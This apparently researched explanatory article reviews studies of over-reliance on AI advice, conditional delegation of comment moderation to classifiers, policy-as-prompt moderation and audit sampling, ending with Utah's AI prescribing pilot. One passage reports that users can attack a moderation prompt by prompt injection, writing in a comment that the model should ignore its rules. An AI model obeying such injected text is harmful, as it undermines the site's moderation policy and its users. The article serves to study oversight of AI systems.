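A fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy compared with no explanation, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. The trial could have been too small to detect a modest benefit, and the students were novices with limited knowledge to challenge the AI.

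In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University report large effects in both directions. In their experiment, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

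The study measured how far participants' ratings separated emergencies from other patients. Compared with working without AI, the most accurate predictions increased this separation by 53% to 67%, while the most misleading ones reduced it by 96% to 120%. A 100% reduction means that both groups get the same average rating, and a larger one means that other patients get a higher average rating than emergencies. For example, if emergencies average 8 and other patients 3 without AI, a 120% reduction turns the five-point gap into minus one.

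Participants working on their own easily handled some of the patients whom the algorithm misjudged. People had the knowledge to correct the AI on these patients but still followed it. Adding annotations to the predictions did not significantly change the results.

The experiment tested AI errors but not distribution shift itself, because it did not compare patients who resembled the algorithm's training data with patients who did not. Its percentages also describe the extremes, the AI's best and most misleading predictions. If every prediction fell at one of these extremes, assistance would still help on average as long as fewer than about a third were misleading, but that average would hide severe mistakes about particular patients. AI Frontiers therefore recommends testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and reporting the results for each separately.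 In Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, Morey concludes that people and AI together must "be able to cope with a poor-performing AI algorithm".

Users' impressions cannot replace such tests. The same AI Frontiers article cites a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown itself may be out of date.

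### Effort falls as the AI improves

Follow-up analyses by Morey, Rayo and Woods suggest that the predictions changed how people thought about the patients and that people could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers do not think their participants were being lazy. In longer and more repetitive work, though, people may also stop looking closely.

In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job applications with a high-quality AI, a lower-quality AI or none. Recruiters with the better AI made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one, who spent more time on the applications and were less likely to simply accept the AI's recommendation. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

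Checking an AI's output takes the same effort every time but helps only when the AI is wrong. If each check takes 30 seconds, a reviewer encounters an error every five minutes on average when the AI errs once in ten cases, but only every 50 minutes when it errs once in a hundred. Most of the checking then seems pointless to the reviewer, and checking less carefully is reasonable as long as the AI stays that reliable.

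That condition no longer holds under distribution shift. A reviewer who has learned from months of familiar cases that the AI is nearly always right will trust it just as much on the first unfamiliar ones. Dell'Acqua did not test such a shift, but in Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, testers' attention faded within one session. Liu and colleagues gave each person only 20 test cases, so their experiment would have missed most of this decline.

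### The average over 106 experiments

The pattern extends well beyond these studies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from the 106 experiments mentioned earlier, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results on different scales, the paper used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

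| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

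People assisted by an AI usually did better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone. Results were more promising for creation tasks, such as writing a text, than for choosing from fixed options, although the average gain on creation tasks was not statistically significant. Neither explanations nor displayed confidence scores made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues point to both over-reliance on the AI and ignoring its sound advice as problems. Experiments on fact-checking have also found that people respond too little to an AI.

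The individual experiments above do not show teams beating both the people and the model on unfamiliar cases, although the average in the last two rows of the table suggests that they should if distribution shift makes the model worse than the people it assists. In Carton and colleagues' study, people were 17 points more accurate than the classifier, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy. On unfamiliar ICPSR defendants, people did slightly better than the model, but no group beat it significantly.

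Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two tasks that one research team ran with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate in both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right and people with the AI got 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone got 81% right and people with the AI got 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, a drop in the AI's accuracy will not by itself produce a good team, because people must also know enough about the unfamiliar cases to recognise the errors. The nursing results suggest that even this knowledge is not always sufficient.

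These averages are not predictions for any particular system. Results varied widely, and differences between the experiments, rather than chance, accounted for nearly 98% of the variation in the comparison with the better of the human or the AI alone. The experiments also predate most current language models, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not examine distribution shift as a factor.

More than 95% of the systems in the analysis were forms of assistance. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, giving some parts of a task to people and others to the AI. Their four results averaged a gain of 0.22 over the better of the two, but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work this way is better.

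## Can people mark out in advance where a model can be trusted?

Moderators who write conditional delegation rules have to know beforehand which kinds of comments the model handles well, rather than notice when it is wrong about a particular comment. Lai and colleagues ran what they believe is the first controlled experiment on whether people can identify those kinds of comments in advance.

They had already seen this problem in practice when they installed a version of their classifier on a Reddit forum to report toxic comments. The moderators asked them to shut it down because too many of its reports were wrong.

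### Combining a keyword with a prediction

Many Reddit moderators write rules for a tool called AutoModerator, which can report or delete every comment that contains a given word. Rules against swear words make mistakes because people often swear without abusing anyone. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the filter on the streaming site Twitch, found profanity in nearly 73% of the filter's false positives on one test set, though that set probably contained many swear words to begin with.

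Lai and colleagues add a second condition. The system reports a comment if it contains word X and the model predicts that it is toxic. The site may then hide the comment or send it to a moderator.

Suppose 400 comments on a site contain a certain swear word, and 240 of them are toxic. A rule that reports all 400 has a precision of 60%. The model flags 250 of the 400, and 225 of those are toxic, so a rule that reports only the comments with the swear word that the model also flags has a precision of 90%. This second rule misses 15 toxic comments and avoids reporting 135 harmless ones.

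The size of the gain depends on how well the model separates toxic from harmless comments that contain the word:

odds that a reported comment is toxic = odds among all comments with the word × (share of toxic ones flagged ÷ share of harmless ones flagged)

In the example, the odds that a comment is toxic start at 240 to 160, or 1.5. The model flags 94% of the toxic comments and 16% of the harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by about 6. That raises them to about 9 to 1, a probability of about 90%. A flag from a weaker model that flags 80% of the toxic comments and 60% of the harmless ones multiplies the odds by only 1.33.

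The table shows both models applied to this word and to a second word that is nearly always abusive, such as a slur. The last column gives toxic reports minus harmless ones.

| Toxic comments among the 400 | What the site reports | Toxic reported | Harmless reported | Precision | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Every comment with the word | 240 | 160 | 60% | 80 |
| 240 | Those the good model flags | 225 | 25 | 90% | 200 |
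| 240 | Those the weak model flags | 192 | 96 | 67% | 96 |
| 380 | Every comment with the word | 380 | 20 | 95% | 360 |
| 380 | Those the good model flags | 356 | 3 | 99% | 353 |
| 380 | Those the weak model flags | 304 | 12 | 96% | 292 |

For the ambiguous swear word, both models improve on the plain keyword rule. For the word that is nearly always abusive, both raise precision slightly but reduce the difference in the last column, because they drop more toxic comments than harmless ones. The reduction is small with the good model and large with the weak one.

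### One model on two sites

Lai and colleagues trained a classifier on about 70,000 comments from discussions between Wikipedia editors. They tested it on 23,000 other Wikipedia comments (in-distribution) and 22,000 Reddit comments (out-of-distribution). One part of the classifier picks out a few words from a comment, and a second part makes the prediction from those words alone, so highlighting them shows all the text the prediction is based on.

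The paper measures the classifier's performance with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall, so a model cannot get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. A precision of 90% and a recall of 72%, for example, give an F1 of 0.8. The classifier's F1 was about 0.8 on Wikipedia and about 0.6 on Reddit. Even with the threshold raised to 0.93, precision on Reddit reached only 0.58, or about two false reports for every three correct ones.

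Before recruiting participants, Lai and colleagues used the true labels to check whether good rules existed, trying every word that occurred in at least 100 comments. On both sites, each of the ten best words gave higher precision than the model had on its own. So trustworthy regions existed, even on Reddit, but it was unclear whether people could find them without the labels.

### Searching for rules

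The researchers recruited 240 US crowdworkers and assigned 30 to each combination of site and interface. They excluded six who got at least two of four simple practice comments wrong, which left 234.

Participants typed a word into a search box, read comments that contained it and decided whether to add it as a rule. They had to submit at least ten rules. No interface showed the true labels or the model's accuracy, so participants had to judge the comments themselves. The interfaces differed in what they showed about the model:

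- The manual interface showed only the comments. Its rules reported every comment with the word, as AutoModerator does.
- The labels interface also showed the model's prediction for each comment.
- The local-explanations interface also highlighted the words behind each toxic prediction.
- The global-explanations interface also listed the 15 words that the model most often relied on.

Participants earned a bonus of ten cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost ten cents for every 100 harmless ones. The bonus could range from zero to two dollars. Lai and colleagues call the number of toxic comments reported minus the number of harmless ones the reward, so one false report cancels out one correct report.

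They also measured precision in two ways:

average precision = sum of the rules' individual precisions ÷ number of rules

union precision = toxic comments that at least one rule reports ÷ all comments that at least one rule reports

Suppose one rule reports 900 comments and is right about 60% of them, while another reports 100 different comments and is right about 95%. Average precision, which describes the typical quality of a person's rules, is 77.5%. Union precision, the share of reports that would be correct if a site used all the rules, is only 63.5% because most of the reports come from the worse rule. The reward is the number of correct reports minus the number of incorrect ones, or 635 − 365 = 270.

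### Results on Wikipedia and Reddit

| Comparison | Wikipedia | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Rules plus model against the model alone, both precision measures | Better | Better |
| Rules plus model against manual rules, average precision | Better with all three interfaces | No significant difference |
| Rules plus model against manual rules, union precision | Better with all three interfaces | Worse with global explanations, otherwise no significant difference |
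| Rules plus model against manual rules, reward | Better with all three interfaces | Worse with global explanations, otherwise no significant difference |

On Wikipedia, the model alone was more precise than people's keyword rules, and the two combined were more precise than either alone. This counts as complementarity, at least in precision. On Reddit, participants improved a poor model, but their keywords alone would have done at least as well.

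The Reddit result resembles the lower half of the invented table. Two very offensive insults dominated the rewards there, and reporting every comment with either of them worked better than consulting the model. People did not need the model to think of these words, since 73% of the manual group chose one and 43% chose the other.

The model was most useful for words that nobody would put in a plain keyword rule. On Wikipedia, "you" was among the ten most rewarding rules participants wrote, because the model could often tell a personal attack from an ordinary reply. On Reddit, "her" was a rewarding rule.

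A rule like this may work with one model and fail with another. In Yue and Vance's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged harmless comments far more often when they contained "you", so the same rule could select the comments that model handles worst. Lai and colleagues leave open how people should update rules when a model changes. This is a pressing question for sites that use Perspective API, because the service is closing and Jigsaw is not offering direct migration support. A site that has tuned rules to Perspective's scores will have to test them again with a new model.

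Participants' confidence did not reflect the difference between the sites. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their trust in the model 3.63 on average and their confidence in their own rules 3.73, with no significant difference between Wikipedia and Reddit. A site therefore cannot rely on rule writers to notice that a model is a poor fit for it.

### Why a list of the model's words made rules worse

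Global explanations are meant to give people an overview of how a model works. In this experiment, they primed participants to choose the words they had seen. Participants who saw the list of words wrote significantly more rules per minute than those who saw only labels, and many more of their rules came from the list. On Reddit, though, their union precision was lower than that of both the labels and manual groups.

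The list was a poor guide to good rules because it ranked words by how often the model relied on them, which does not measure how often the model was right. On Reddit, only 6 of the 15 words gave higher precision than the model alone. Lai and colleagues suspect that people copied words from the list without carefully examining the model's predictions.

The paper's main example is the f-word, which is common on Reddit but often harmless there. But 58.6% of both the global-explanations group, which saw the list, and the labels group chose it, so it does not explain why the global-explanations group did worse. A better example is "idiot", which was on the list but not among the six good words. It was one of the ten most popular rules only in the global-explanations group, where 34.5% chose it.

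People's use of the f-word as a rule suggests that predictions alone can mislead them. Seeing the model's labels seems to have drawn people towards this rule whether or not the model handled the word well. On Reddit, it was among the ten most popular rules in all three groups that saw the labels, but not in the manual group. On Wikipedia, where it was a good rule, more than 60% of the people who saw labels chose it, compared with 37% of the manual group.

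Priming lowered union precision but not average precision. A few common, imprecise words would cause this pattern, because one bad rule among ten barely changes the average but can generate most of the reports. A site that checks rules one at a time could approve a set that performs badly as a whole.

Lai and colleagues suggest choosing the listed words by some indicator of precision, such as the model's confidence, or reminding people to look for wrong predictions. Sites can also measure precision directly. If moderators review 50 flagged comments that contain a word and find 40 of them toxic, the estimated precision is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. At 30 seconds per comment, the review takes 25 minutes per word. Moderators usually have records of past decisions, so they may not need new labels.

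### How far Reddit tests distribution shift

The Reddit comments differed from the Wikipedia comments in how they were labelled as well as in their language. The Wikipedia comments come from *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), in which about ten people judged whether each one contained a personal attack or harassment. The Reddit comments come from *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech* (Qian, Bethke and colleagues, 2019), in which three people judged whether each one was hate speech, which Facebook's definition describes as a direct attack based on characteristics such as race, religion or disability.

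Calling another user an idiot is a personal attack but not usually hate speech under that definition. A model trained on personal-attack labels can therefore flag the insult correctly by those labels and still be marked wrong on Reddit. This change in labels, rather than unfamiliar comments, may explain some of the drop in F1 and some of the apparent weakness of general insults as rules.

The way Qian and colleagues collected their data may also have helped the manual rules, which relied on keywords. They chose ten forums from a list of toxic ones, searched them for comments with hate keywords and kept the conversations around those comments. As a result, 24% of the comments were hate speech, and comments with well-known hateful words were probably far more common than on an ordinary forum.

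The Wikipedia data were unusual too. Wulczyn and colleagues added many comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, which raised the share of attacks from 0.9% in their random sample to 11.7%. A model with 80% precision and 80% recall on the enriched data would wrongly flag about 2.7% of harmless comments. If it made errors at the same rates on the random sample, its precision would be only about 22%, because attacks are much rarer there. The real fall could be smaller, because harmless comments by quarrelsome users are probably harder to classify than most.

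Keyword rules might help more under those conditions than they did in the experiment. Abuse is more common among comments containing a well-chosen keyword than on the site as a whole, so a comment the model flags is more likely to be abusive if it contains that word. These data don't show how large the benefit would be.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between the sites can be read as a comparison of a strong model with a weak one, that crowdworkers may know Reddit's language better than Wikipedia's, and that a few offensive words happened to work well on the Reddit data. A cleaner test would keep the same site and labels and change only the kind of comment, much as Liu and colleagues did when they withheld younger defendants from training.

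### Time saved and abuse missed

The main argument for conditional delegation is that it scales better than assistance. Lai and colleagues made this argument but did not measure the advantage, because no group in their experiment reviewed comments one by one. A simple calculation supports their claim that delegation saves time. Participants spent about ten minutes writing about ten rules, while reading all 23,000 Wikipedia comments at 30 seconds each would take about 190 hours.

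However, those 190 hours would produce a decision on every comment, while the rules affect only comments that contain a chosen word, and the experiment ignored the rest. Missing abuse does not lower either precision measure, and it affects the reward only as a lost gain. A participant could score well on precision by choosing ten rare slurs and still leave most abuse in place.

Lai and colleagues reply that many moderators already work this way. Volunteers have little time, and they let comments pass if no AutoModerator rule matches them. The experiment did not test sending the remaining comments to moderators or another model. Without such a fallback, keyword rules would miss abuse like the Polish post about curtains, which contained no obvious insult.

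The social network Bluesky shows how fixed rules can leave gaps. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that an outside company's classifier scores images in many categories, but Bluesky's rules act on only some of those scores and ignore the others, however high they are. The study attributes at least 10.7% of 336 comparable unlabeled posts to this gap. Unlike Lai and colleagues' rules, which depend on words in the post, Bluesky's depend on the model's output, but people still chose in advance what the system would ignore. The study also notes that people can audit and explain explicit rules, and that such rules work at large scale.

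The participants in Lai and colleagues' experiment were crowdworkers, not moderators, and 149 of the 234 said they knew little or nothing about content moderation. The researchers consider crowdworkers good enough for comparing the interfaces, since many real moderators are part-time volunteers with varying expertise. The researchers expect experts to do better, but experts would probably also write better manual rules, so the advantage of adding a model could grow or shrink.

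### Can people describe where a model fails?

Keyword rules are easy to write because a word is either in a comment or not. In many other tasks, people have to describe where the model can be trusted in more general terms, and several experiments suggest that they find this hard.

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) tested people under unusually favourable conditions. ("Defer" in the title means letting the AI answer, which is delegation here.) Its simulated AI answered questions about Wikipedia passages and was always right on some groups of topics and always wrong on others. The study split 150 crowdworkers into three groups, one of which studied nine examples of where the AI succeeded or failed, writing a rule after each. They then faced 15 new questions, which they could answer themselves or hand to the AI without seeing its answer.

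The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely the final answers matched the correct ones. The untaught group had one advantage, because it could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

| | Taught with examples | Untaught |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 57.6 |
| Questions people answered themselves | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Questions people gave to the AI | 50.7 | 57.8 |

Teaching helped people recognise questions they should answer themselves, but it did not help them recognise questions they could safely delegate. Only about half of the taught participants described the AI's strengths and weaknesses accurately. Those who did scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest. Writing an accurate description may have helped them, but careful people may also write better descriptions and give better answers. Teaching had no visible benefit on topics the lessons had not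 covered, though there were too few such questions for a firm conclusion.

Two members of that research team later co-wrote *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which describes an algorithm that searches for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model then writes a description of each group. The paper presents this as a way to automate writing the kind of rule that Lai and colleagues had people write by hand.

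They tested it by asking people whether blurred street photographs contained a traffic light. The AI alone was right 79.0% of the time and people alone 78.5%. People who saw the AI's predictions got 77.2%, and those who had also learned the rules got 82.6%, a significant improvement. When the screen repeated the relevant advice during the task, accuracy was 79.9%, not significantly better than with no lesson.

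On multiple-choice exam questions, learning the rules made no difference (74.4% with the lesson and 75.0% without). Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI's written explanations already showed when it was unsure. People still made every decision in both tasks, so the experiments show that accurate descriptions of a model's weaknesses can improve assistance, but they didn't test whether delegation based on those descriptions would work.

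Developers can also tell people directly where a model is weak. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 participants on three tasks, which used fake hotel reviews, bird photographs and satellite images. Vaccaro and colleagues drew on this study for their comparison of the first two tasks. Cabrera and colleagues' simulated AI was right on 95% of ordinary cases, but only 40% in one special group and 20% in another. Some participants saw a warning that gave the AI's accuracy whenever a case belonged to one of these groups.

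In the review and bird tasks, people who saw the warnings were significantly more accurate than people without AI, but not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the AI's predictions. The warnings worked as intended for two similar kinds of woodpecker. People could tell the birds apart on their own, made mistakes by following the AI when they saw only its predictions, and their accuracy recovered when warnings marked it as unreliable.

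In the review task, the warnings did not improve accuracy on the special groups. One group was reviews with more than three exclamation marks, where the AI was right only 20% of the time. There were two possible answers, so people could have been right 80% of the time by always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

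Conditional delegation avoids part of this problem because a person who writes a rule only has to keep the model away from cases it handles badly and does not need to know the right answer to each one.

A plausible description of a region can also be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), 15 people used tools that group images on which a model makes mistakes. A description could fit most of the images in a group even though the model did not do badly on all images that fit it. People also drew different conclusions from the same group of images. A rule that sounds right therefore needs testing on new cases before people use it to decide where to trust the model.

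Lai and colleagues chose keywords because moderators already used them, but the same design could use other conditions. They suggest that doctors could choose the groups of patients for whom an AI may send alerts. They also propose combining conditions on the input with the model's confidence, the alternative way to choose which cases the model decides. Some newer tools also accept policies in plain language. *VIRENA* (2026), a platform for social media research, lets researchers define a moderation rule as a list of keywords, a text pattern or a prompt to a language model.

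Setting limits in advance also suits AI agents. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of what people want from such agents, recommends letting users delegate work while specifying when the agent must ask for approval. The survey measured preferences, so it does not show whether users would choose the right points for approval.

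## How can people supervise a policy instead of each decision?

A moderator who writes a rule decides thousands of cases at once, most of them about comments that nobody has posted yet. The moderator's work shifts from judging each comment to writing the policy and checking some of its results.

### AutoModerator

Reddit's volunteer moderators have long worked this way with AutoModerator. Besides simple keyword rules, they can write regular expressions, which are patterns that can match many spellings in one line, such as both "loser" and "looooser". Only people who know this syntax can use all of the tool's flexibility.

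For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 other moderators about the tool. According to MIT Technology Review's (2019) summary of the findings, moderators relied on it heavily, but people still had to correct its mistakes. Jhaver and colleagues concluded that moderators needed audit tools to help them tune their rules.

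*The Effects of Machine-Powered Content Moderation* (2022) found that, across 156 Reddit communities, moderators who delegated work to bots did 20.2% more corrective and 14.9% more supportive work with community members.

### Putting the policy in a prompt

A language model can apply a policy written in ordinary sentences. The site's software puts the policy and a comment into one prompt, and the model returns "keep" or "remove". The gaming forum's policy might read, "Remove insults aimed at other members, but keep friendly taunts before a match." Under this policy, the model could keep the "absolute menace" joke, which a keyword rule cannot distinguish from abuse, although the model may need the thread in its prompt to identify the two members as friends.

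*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Spotify, contrasts writing the policy in a prompt with the older method, in which experts write guidelines, annotators use them to label examples, and engineers train a classifier on the labels. When the policy changes under the older method, someone has to relabel the old examples, which is often impractical. An edit to a prompt takes effect on the next comment.

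A site can use both a prompt to instruct the model on what to decide and conditional delegation rules to specify where its decisions take effect.

The disadvantage is that one ambiguous sentence in the policy can affect every decision, whereas in a large labelled dataset other examples dilute one annotator's misreading. Palla and colleagues also cite studies in which bullet points, capital letters or extra spaces changed a model's performance. Moderators therefore have to compare the model's decisions with human judgments of the same comments to tell whether a policy works, rather than just reread it.

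Tools built for this purpose include Meta's Llama Guard, which labels posts according to a list of safety categories, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies a developer's written policy and explains each decision. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes both but says that sites do not yet widely use such models without human involvement.

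### Labels, rules or prompts?

*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways for people without programming experience to build a filter. The 37 participants, recruited at two US universities, imagined running a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral. Each participant first marked 100 real comments "keep" or "remove" according to personal taste, which gave the researchers an answer key for each person.

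Participants then spent 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order. In one, they labelled examples, and a classifier learned from those labels and selected the comments it was least certain about for labelling. In another, they wrote rules based on words and phrases, with exceptions. In the third, they described unwanted comments to a version of GPT-4 from 2023. The table gives the differences between the finished filters in percentage points and marks the statistically significant ones with an asterisk.

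| Comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules minus labels | +9.7* | −2.7 | +3.6 | −0.4 |
| Prompts minus labels | +7.4 | +20.5* | +14.1* | −0.3 |
| Prompts minus rules | −2.3 | +23.2* | +10.5* | +0.1 |

Prompts found far more of the unwanted comments than rules did, but they were no more accurate overall. Participants wanted to remove about 35 of their 100 comments on average, so the 23-point gain in recall amounts to about eight more correct removals. Since accuracy hardly changed, prompts must also have removed about eight more comments that the participant wanted to keep. Prompts therefore suit someone who minds missing abuse more than losing acceptable comments.

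Prompts were also quick to write but hard to improve. On average, they reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes, while rules kept improving for the full 15. Participants tended to add new categories of unwanted comments instead of narrowing the existing ones, so precision stalled. One participant's filter removed "Jessica is the best" for no obvious reason. Another participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but the model still failed to remove that comment. Some began writing rule-like prompts that listed forbidden words.

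When participants ranked the three systems for real use, no system was significantly more popular than another. They found labelling easiest when they could recognise but not define what they disliked, and rules easiest for a specific topic, such as one distressing news event.

Newer models might follow prompts better. The experiment also used comments from the same three videos to build and test the filters, so it does not show how the filters would handle unfamiliar comments. Wang and colleagues note that a new political event can start discussions that did not exist when someone wrote the filter.

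### Is a written policy enough?

Neumann and colleagues argue that it is not, even if models become much more accurate. They point out that a prompt cannot guarantee a model's behaviour. Models prioritise their developers' instructions over those of the sites that use them, so a moderation policy is only one of several sets of instructions. Users can also attack the policy through prompt injection, for example by telling the model in a comment to ignore its rules.

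Defenders can answer that trained classifiers and human moderators have no guarantee either, and that a site can measure how often each is wrong. This answer is weaker against deliberate attacks. Once someone finds a wording that fools the model, others can copy it, so last month's error rate may be a poor guide to next month's.

Neumann and colleagues also worry that volunteers may lose expertise if a model applies their rules. Volunteers who apply the rules themselves learn how their community talks, and they use that knowledge to revise the rules. If a model does this work, they may start writing whatever rules the model can follow. Wang and colleagues saw some of this happen. One participant said, "I had to change my wording to match what AI would understand."

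In the Reddit study, moderators with bots interacted more with their members, which partly answers this concern. However, the study measured what moderators did, not what they knew. Regular audits would also keep moderators reading real comments, though far fewer of them.

The last objection is that a model cannot take responsibility for a decision. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation. On large platforms, that would bring back the workload that led sites to automate. A site could instead name the people who answer for the policy and let users appeal to them, which would meet much of the objection without involving a person in every decision. Neumann and colleagues argue from principle and earlier research, and do not compare communities that use prompts with those that do not.

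### What a random sample can measure

To estimate precision, a site draws removed comments at random and asks people to judge them. The reviewers should not see the model's label, since people tend to follow it. The number of comments needed is:

sample size = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

Here p is the expected precision, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. To estimate a precision of 90% to within 2 percentage points, the site needs 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0004, or about 860 decisions. At 30 seconds each, that takes about seven hours. A margin of 1 point would require four times as many decisions.

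The sample size needed for an audit hardly depends on the total number of decisions. It is about 800 for a site with 10,000 removals and about 860 for one with a billion, so auditing scales much better than reviewing every case.

Checking removed comments doesn't measure how much abuse the system left up, so estimating recall requires a second sample, drawn from the comments that remain. On the invented home site from the first section, the classifier flags 720 toxic comments and misses 280 among the 9,200 it leaves up, a recall of 72%. A random sample of 860 of those 9,200 would contain about 26 toxic comments. With the usual sampling error, the site could conclude only that recall is between about 65% and 80%. The estimate becomes less precise as abuse becomes rarer. At the 0.29% rate of hateful tweets that Tonneau and colleagues measured on Twitter, a random sample of 860 tweets would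 include two or three hateful ones.

A larger sample cannot correct the reviewers' own mistakes. If the true precision is 90% and reviewers misjudge 5% of comments in each direction, the audit will measure it as about 86%. Having two people judge each comment separately at least shows how often they disagree.

### Finding rare errors

A sample that measures the average well can easily miss a rare type of error altogether. The chance that it contains at least one example is:

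chance = 1 − (1 − error frequency)^(sample size)

| How often the error occurs | Chance that 860 decisions include one | Decisions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 58% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 300,000 |

On a site that makes a million decisions a day, an error that affects 1 in 10,000 decisions harms 100 people daily. An audit of 860 decisions has an 8% chance of including at least one case, so with a new audit every week, the first example would appear after about 12 weeks on average. The reviewer would then have to recognise it as part of a pattern instead of recording it as an isolated mistake.

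Out-of-distribution errors are often rare in this sense because they cluster in a dialect, a topic or a new piece of slang that makes up a small part of the total. Sampling by stratum can make these errors easier to find. The site divides its decisions into groups (strata), such as languages or types of violation, and samples each one separately. Suppose every case of the 1-in-10,000 error occurs in one language that accounts for 1% of decisions. The error then affects 1 in 100 decisions in that language, so a 95% chance of finding it requires a sample of 300 decisions instead of 30,000.

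The site can still calculate its overall precision if it weights each stratum by its real size:

overall precision = Σ (stratum's share of removals × precision in the stratum)

If a filter's precision is 90.7% for 99% of its removals and 23% for the remaining 1%, all in one language, its overall precision is 90.0%. This average barely reflects that most removals in that language are wrong. A simple random sample of 860 removals would include about nine in that language, too few for a reliable estimate.

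Stratified sampling works only if someone divides the cases in a useful way, and no one can list in advance every kind of comment that will be unlike the model's training data. One option is to sample more heavily from the comments least similar to that data. Appeals and user reports can also expose errors that no one thought to look for, though they do not give an error rate.

Performance can also drift, or change after a successful audit, as users, topics or the model change. A site can rerun a fixed set of test comments whenever it updates the model or edits the prompt, but it needs fresh samples to detect changes in how users write. If precision falls from 90% to 85%, two samples of 860 will usually show a clear drop, but two samples of 100 often differ by that much through chance alone. Between audits, a sudden change in the share of comments removed is an easy-to-monitor warning sign,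 though it does not show whether the model or the users changed.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah regulators are applying staged supervision to medicine. An AI from Nolla Health may prescribe acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit in a one-year pilot that ends on 5 October 2027. Human oversight decreases over three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

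In the pilot, people set the AI's limits beforehand. The AI uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose from preapproved topical treatments, and it may not prescribe oral drugs. "Hard stops" block minors, people with severe acne and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding, or refer them to a clinician. The pilot therefore combines conditional delegation with deferral.

Accounts of the stages differ. The table compares ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, whose description of the stages also applies to a physical therapy pilot.

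| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | State office |
|---|---|---|
| Approval first | A physician approves every prescription for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| Review afterwards | A physician reviews prescriptions daily, for 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly |
| Sampling | Physicians review a sample weekly | Monthly audits cover at least 10%, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |

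According to the state office, a company can apply to leave the first stage only after physicians agree with at least 95% of the AI's prescriptions and the AI misses no hard stops "across hundreds of cases". With more cases, an AI whose true agreement rate is below 95% is less likely to reach that threshold by chance. If the true rate were 92%, the AI would reach 95% in about 18% of tests with 100 prescriptions, but in only about 3% of tests with 300.

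Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. Such figures can be too high if physicians see the recommendation before forming their own opinion, because the nursing and medical student experiments showed that an AI's answer easily sways people. The early patients may also differ from those who sign up later, so a high agreement rate in the first stage could still fall afterwards.

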